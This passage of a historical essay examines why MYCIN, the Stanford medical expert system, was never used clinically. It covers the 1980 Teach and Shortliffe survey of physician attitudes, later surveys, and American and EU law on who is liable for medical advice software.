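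The technical obstacles also lasted longer than the objection implies. *Reality Checkup*, a Scientific American article published about three decades after the group froze MYCIN, describes a hospital stay by Peter Szolovits, one of the critics of 1987. He noticed that machines with related jobs didn't communicate with each other, and that his electronic record lacked information that was on paper. Shortliffe explained in the same article that separate electronic records are hard to combine because they may use different terms. He named unrealistic expectations as a major problem for early medical AI in general. He also mentioned usability, recalling that doctors had to leave the patient's room to use the early diagnostic programs.

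## Physician acceptance and legal liability: the survey and the record

Some popular accounts, unlike MYCIN's builders, say the program wasn't used in hospitals because people feared lawsuits or doctors didn't trust a computer. *The Doctor Program That Outperformed Doctors*, a web page about MYCIN, gives both reasons. The page is not a careful source, since it repeats the mistaken 69% score and presents it as diagnostic accuracy, although the blinded study rated treatment plans. A survey by MYCIN's own group provides better evidence on trust.

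### The 1980 survey of physicians

Through the 1970s, MYCIN's builders mostly relied on intuition about what doctors would accept. In August 1980, Stanford hosted a workshop on AI in medicine with a two-day course for doctors, and the group used the opportunity to survey them. Randy Teach, a doctoral student in educational psychology, joined the project that summer and brought the skills it needed in statistics and survey design.

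Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, reported answers from 146 physicians. Eighty-five had registered for a course and answered before it began. The other 61 were a comparison group, the 41% who replied when the researchers wrote to a random sample of 149 Stanford clinical faculty and affiliated doctors in the surrounding community.

The questionnaire first listed eight uses of computers in medicine, from keeping records to substituting for doctors in areas with too few. On average, the doctors accepted between five and six of the eight. Surgeons accepted an average of 4.35, while doctors in fields such as internal medicine and pediatrics accepted 6.03. Doctors were more willing to accept programs that helped them than programs that took over their work.

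The next part listed 17 possible effects of programs that, like MYCIN, advise doctors about patients. Scores ran from -2 to +2, and the direction is easy to misread. Most of the effects were harms, and a positive score means that doctors thought the harm unlikely. These are some of the averages:

| Possible effect of advice programs | Average score |
|---|---|
| More government control of medical practice | -0.26 |
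| Patients blaming the program for errors | -0.23 |
| Higher cost of care | -0.14 |
| Serious legal and ethical problems, such as malpractice | +0.32 |
| A threat to the physician's self-image | +0.32 |
| Less need for specialists | +0.99 |
| Less efficient use of the physician's time | +1.05 |

The first three were the only effects of the 17 that doctors, on average, thought likely. They thought serious legal and ethical problems mildly unlikely, but opinions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.06, so a fair number of doctors probably expected such problems. The question combined legal problems with ethical ones, so the score doesn't show how doctors felt about lawsuits alone. Doctors expected patients to blame the program, so the score for blame isn't evidence that doctors feared lawsuits either.

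The doctors surveyed didn't expect advice programs to replace specialists or to lower patients' opinion of doctors (+0.45). Teach and Shortliffe concluded that any resistance did not come from fear of losing jobs or prestige.

MYCIN's builders believed that doctors would reject it because a consultation took too long, yet the doctors surveyed thought wasted time was the least likely harm. This is probably because they were imagining advice programs in general. Nearly half (46%) had no experience with computers. A doctor could easily like the idea of a computer consultant but still refuse to type answers to 50 questions.

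Private practitioners were less optimistic than academics. Their score averaged +0.22 over all 17 effects, compared with +0.55 for academics and +0.64 for doctors in training. Teach and Shortliffe describe the private practitioners' expectations as slightly negative, but their table shows a positive score. The gap mattered because the builders had designed MYCIN mainly for doctors outside universities. Scores differed by a similar amount with computer experience, from +0.24 for doctors with little or none to +0.63 for those with extensive experience.

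### What doctors wanted from a program

The last part of the questionnaire covered what an advice program should be able to do. A positive score here means doctors thought a feature was important. The ability to explain its advice scored highest, at 1.42, followed by access at any time and place, at 1.14. Teach and Shortliffe rank a program's ability to understand and update its own knowledge second in their text, but in the table both parts of that ability scored lower (0.99 and 0.84).

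Doctors didn't insist on perfection. They gave "Should never make an error in treatment planning" a score of -0.25, and never making a wrong diagnosis -0.45. Teach and Shortliffe inferred that doctors would accept a program as good as a human expert if it could also explain itself and was easy to work with. If so, MYCIN's scores in the meningitis study were probably good enough. Doctors were open to advice from a program, but they gave the lowest score, -0.80, to the idea that it should become the standard for acceptable medical practice.

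MYCIN already partly met the main demand, which was for explanations. Besides answering "WHY", it could show how it had reached a conclusion and, after the consultation, explain why it had rejected a particular organism. But it couldn't give the medical theory behind a rule, and it gave students and specialists the same explanations. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that these explanations didn't let a doctor see quickly why the program reasoned as it did.

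MYCIN's builders had long believed that explanations were crucial, and that doctors had rejected earlier, purely statistical programs largely because those programs gave none. They admitted in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that only a controlled study in a clinic could prove that explanations made a difference. The survey was not such a study, so although it shows that doctors valued explanations, it doesn't show that better ones would have led them to use MYCIN.

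About half of the doctors who took the course filled in the questionnaire again afterward. Their average score for demands rose from 0.44 to 0.72, while their expectations barely changed. Learning more about these programs seems to have made doctors want more from them without making them more worried.

The survey has other limits. All the doctors in the comparison group had ties to Stanford, most of the doctors the researchers wrote to didn't reply, and people who sign up for a course on medical computing are probably more interested in it than most. Teach and Shortliffe warned in a footnote that they couldn't generalize with certainty to the whole country, but later wrote that there was no reason to expect a national survey to differ markedly. The survey also came almost two years after the group froze MYCIN, so it can't have influenced that decision.

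A larger survey, *Why doctors don't use computers*, found more concern about the law. It covered 644 practicing physicians, 141 residents and 148 medical students. The physicians saw that computers could improve care, but worried about legal and ethical problems, threats to privacy, and control by governments and hospitals. Unlike the Stanford survey, this one also looked at behavior, and found that attitudes significantly affected how much physicians used a hospital's computer information system. That makes it more plausible that distrust could keep doctors from using a program. But the hospital's system was not a computer consultant like MYCIN, and the effect of attitudes in general doesn't show that legal worries reduced use.

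### Did fear of lawsuits stop MYCIN?

MYCIN's builders discussed liability in connection with the program's explanations. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, a doctor has to understand the possible causes of a patient's illness and the alternative treatments, and may be legally negligent otherwise. The chapter adds that doctors were well aware of legal guidelines against prescribing a drug without understanding why it was appropriate. On this view, the law was a reason to build a program that could explain its advice. The builders didn't list liability among their reasons for not trying MYCIN on the wards. Yu and colleagues left the legal implications open in 1979, and the builders' 1984 chapters don't settle them.

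No record has come to light of a lawsuit over MYCIN, a legal opinion against using it, or a hospital refusing it on legal grounds. The absence of a lawsuit means little because doctors never used the program in routine care, but the absence of a refusal is more informative. The builders openly admitted that they had lost interest in putting MYCIN into practice, and since they gave that unflattering reason, they were probably not hiding a legal one. Still, people may have discussed legal worries without writing them down, and a hospital's lawyers might have objected if the group had ever asked to use MYCIN on patients.

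Related programs provide better evidence, because fear of lawsuits clearly didn't keep all of them out of Californian medicine. Doctors at Stanford used ONCOCIN, although a mistake with chemotherapy drugs could be as serious as a mistake with antibiotics. *Computer-Aided Medicine* (Mortimer, 1989), a law journal note on liability, reports that PUFF, the lung-test program, was in daily use at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco.

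ONCOCIN is an imperfect comparison because it mostly applied written treatment protocols, so a doctor who followed its advice could point to a document that other specialists had approved. MYCIN's rules recorded the judgment of a few specialists at one university, which might have been harder to defend in court. Liability could therefore have been a bigger problem for MYCIN, but there is no direct evidence that it was.

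### Who would have been liable?

In the late 1970s, nobody could have told a hospital with confidence what legal status a program that gives medical advice had. Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985), in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs*, were still asking that question and wrote that few if any definitive answers were available. As late as 1989, Mortimer found no malpractice case or standard for computer programs. Legal writers could only predict how American courts would apply existing law.

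They expected the doctor to carry most of the responsibility. A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to show that the doctor fell short of what a reasonable doctor would have done in the same circumstances, and that this caused the injury. Mortimer borrows a comparison with navigational charts. A ship's officer can rely on a chart's data but still has to use judgment in steering. Similarly, a doctor could rely on a program to flag abnormal test results, but would have to notice any unusual susceptibility in a patient that the program didn't take into account.

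A doctor would have found it hard to blame the program. Frank (1988), in *What AI Practitioners Should Know about the Law Part Two*, pointed out that a doctor who did so would be admitting they had let a computer act as a doctor. He thought a profession that reserves its work for licensed members must accept full responsibility for their mistakes.

A hospital that used such a program could also be sued. Mortimer thought courts might hold hospitals strictly liable for injuries from fully automatic equipment, such as computers that control intensive care. Strict liability means the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. MYCIN would probably have been treated differently, because it advised a doctor rather than treating the patient directly. In *Magrine v. Krasnica*, a New Jersey case from 1967, a needle broke in a dental patient's jaw because of a hidden defect. The court declined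 to hold the dentist strictly liable, since he was no better able than the patient to discover the defect.

The developer's liability depended on whether software was a product or a service. Manufacturers of defective products generally face strict liability, while service providers are liable only if they are negligent. Frank wrote that no court had yet decided in an injury case which category software belonged to. Mortimer argued for treating mass-produced medical programs as products and custom-built ones as services.

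Even for a product, Mortimer wanted strict liability to apply only to production errors, and the more lenient negligence standard to apply to design errors. With a program like MYCIN, the two could have been hard to distinguish. If a specialist chose a certainty factor of 0.4 and a programmer typed 0.8, that would be a production error. If the specialist wrongly chose 0.8, that would be closer to a design error, although the bad advice would be the same.

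A doctor who had to compensate a patient might also have tried to recover the money from the developer. Frank thought this would be difficult. The doctor would have lost only money, and strict liability generally covers physical injury and property damage, so the doctor would have to prove that the developer had been careless. Showing that the advice was wrong wouldn't be enough, since the law requires human doctors to be reasonable but doesn't require them to be right every time. Specialists in the meningitis study disagreed so often that it could have been very hard to show that a particular MYCIN plan was unreasonable.

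But Frank also expected courts to demand more testing and clearer warnings for programs that lacked a reliable model of cause and effect. MYCIN's rules contained little causal knowledge, so its developers would probably have faced this higher standard. The specialists who supplied the rules might also have been at risk. *Expert Systems*, an article on liability in a management journal, lists them with programmers and users as people who could face legal trouble.

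Liability could also have encouraged doctors to use these programs. Mortimer thought courts might one day hold doctors liable for not relying on a program that proved more reliable than human judgment. Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely (1989), in *Computers in medicine*, argued that a doctor might be liable for failing to use even an uncommon technology if it was accessible and reduced the risk to patients. This argument would hardly have applied to MYCIN in 1978, when it ran on one research computer and nobody had shown that it helped patients.

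The legal position of American doctors in 2025 and 2026 is still much as these writers described it. Neither following an AI program's advice nor rejecting it settles whether a doctor was negligent. Courts ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, usually relying on expert witnesses, and this can be hard to establish while medical practice is changing quickly. Some states have added specific duties. In Texas, a law in force since September 2025 lets doctors use AI to recommend diagnoses and treatments, but they have to review the records it creates and tell patients that they are using it. The European Union has settled the old question of whether software is a product. A directive covering products that go on sale after December 9, 2026 treats it as one, so patients injured by a defective program won't have to prove that its developer was careless.
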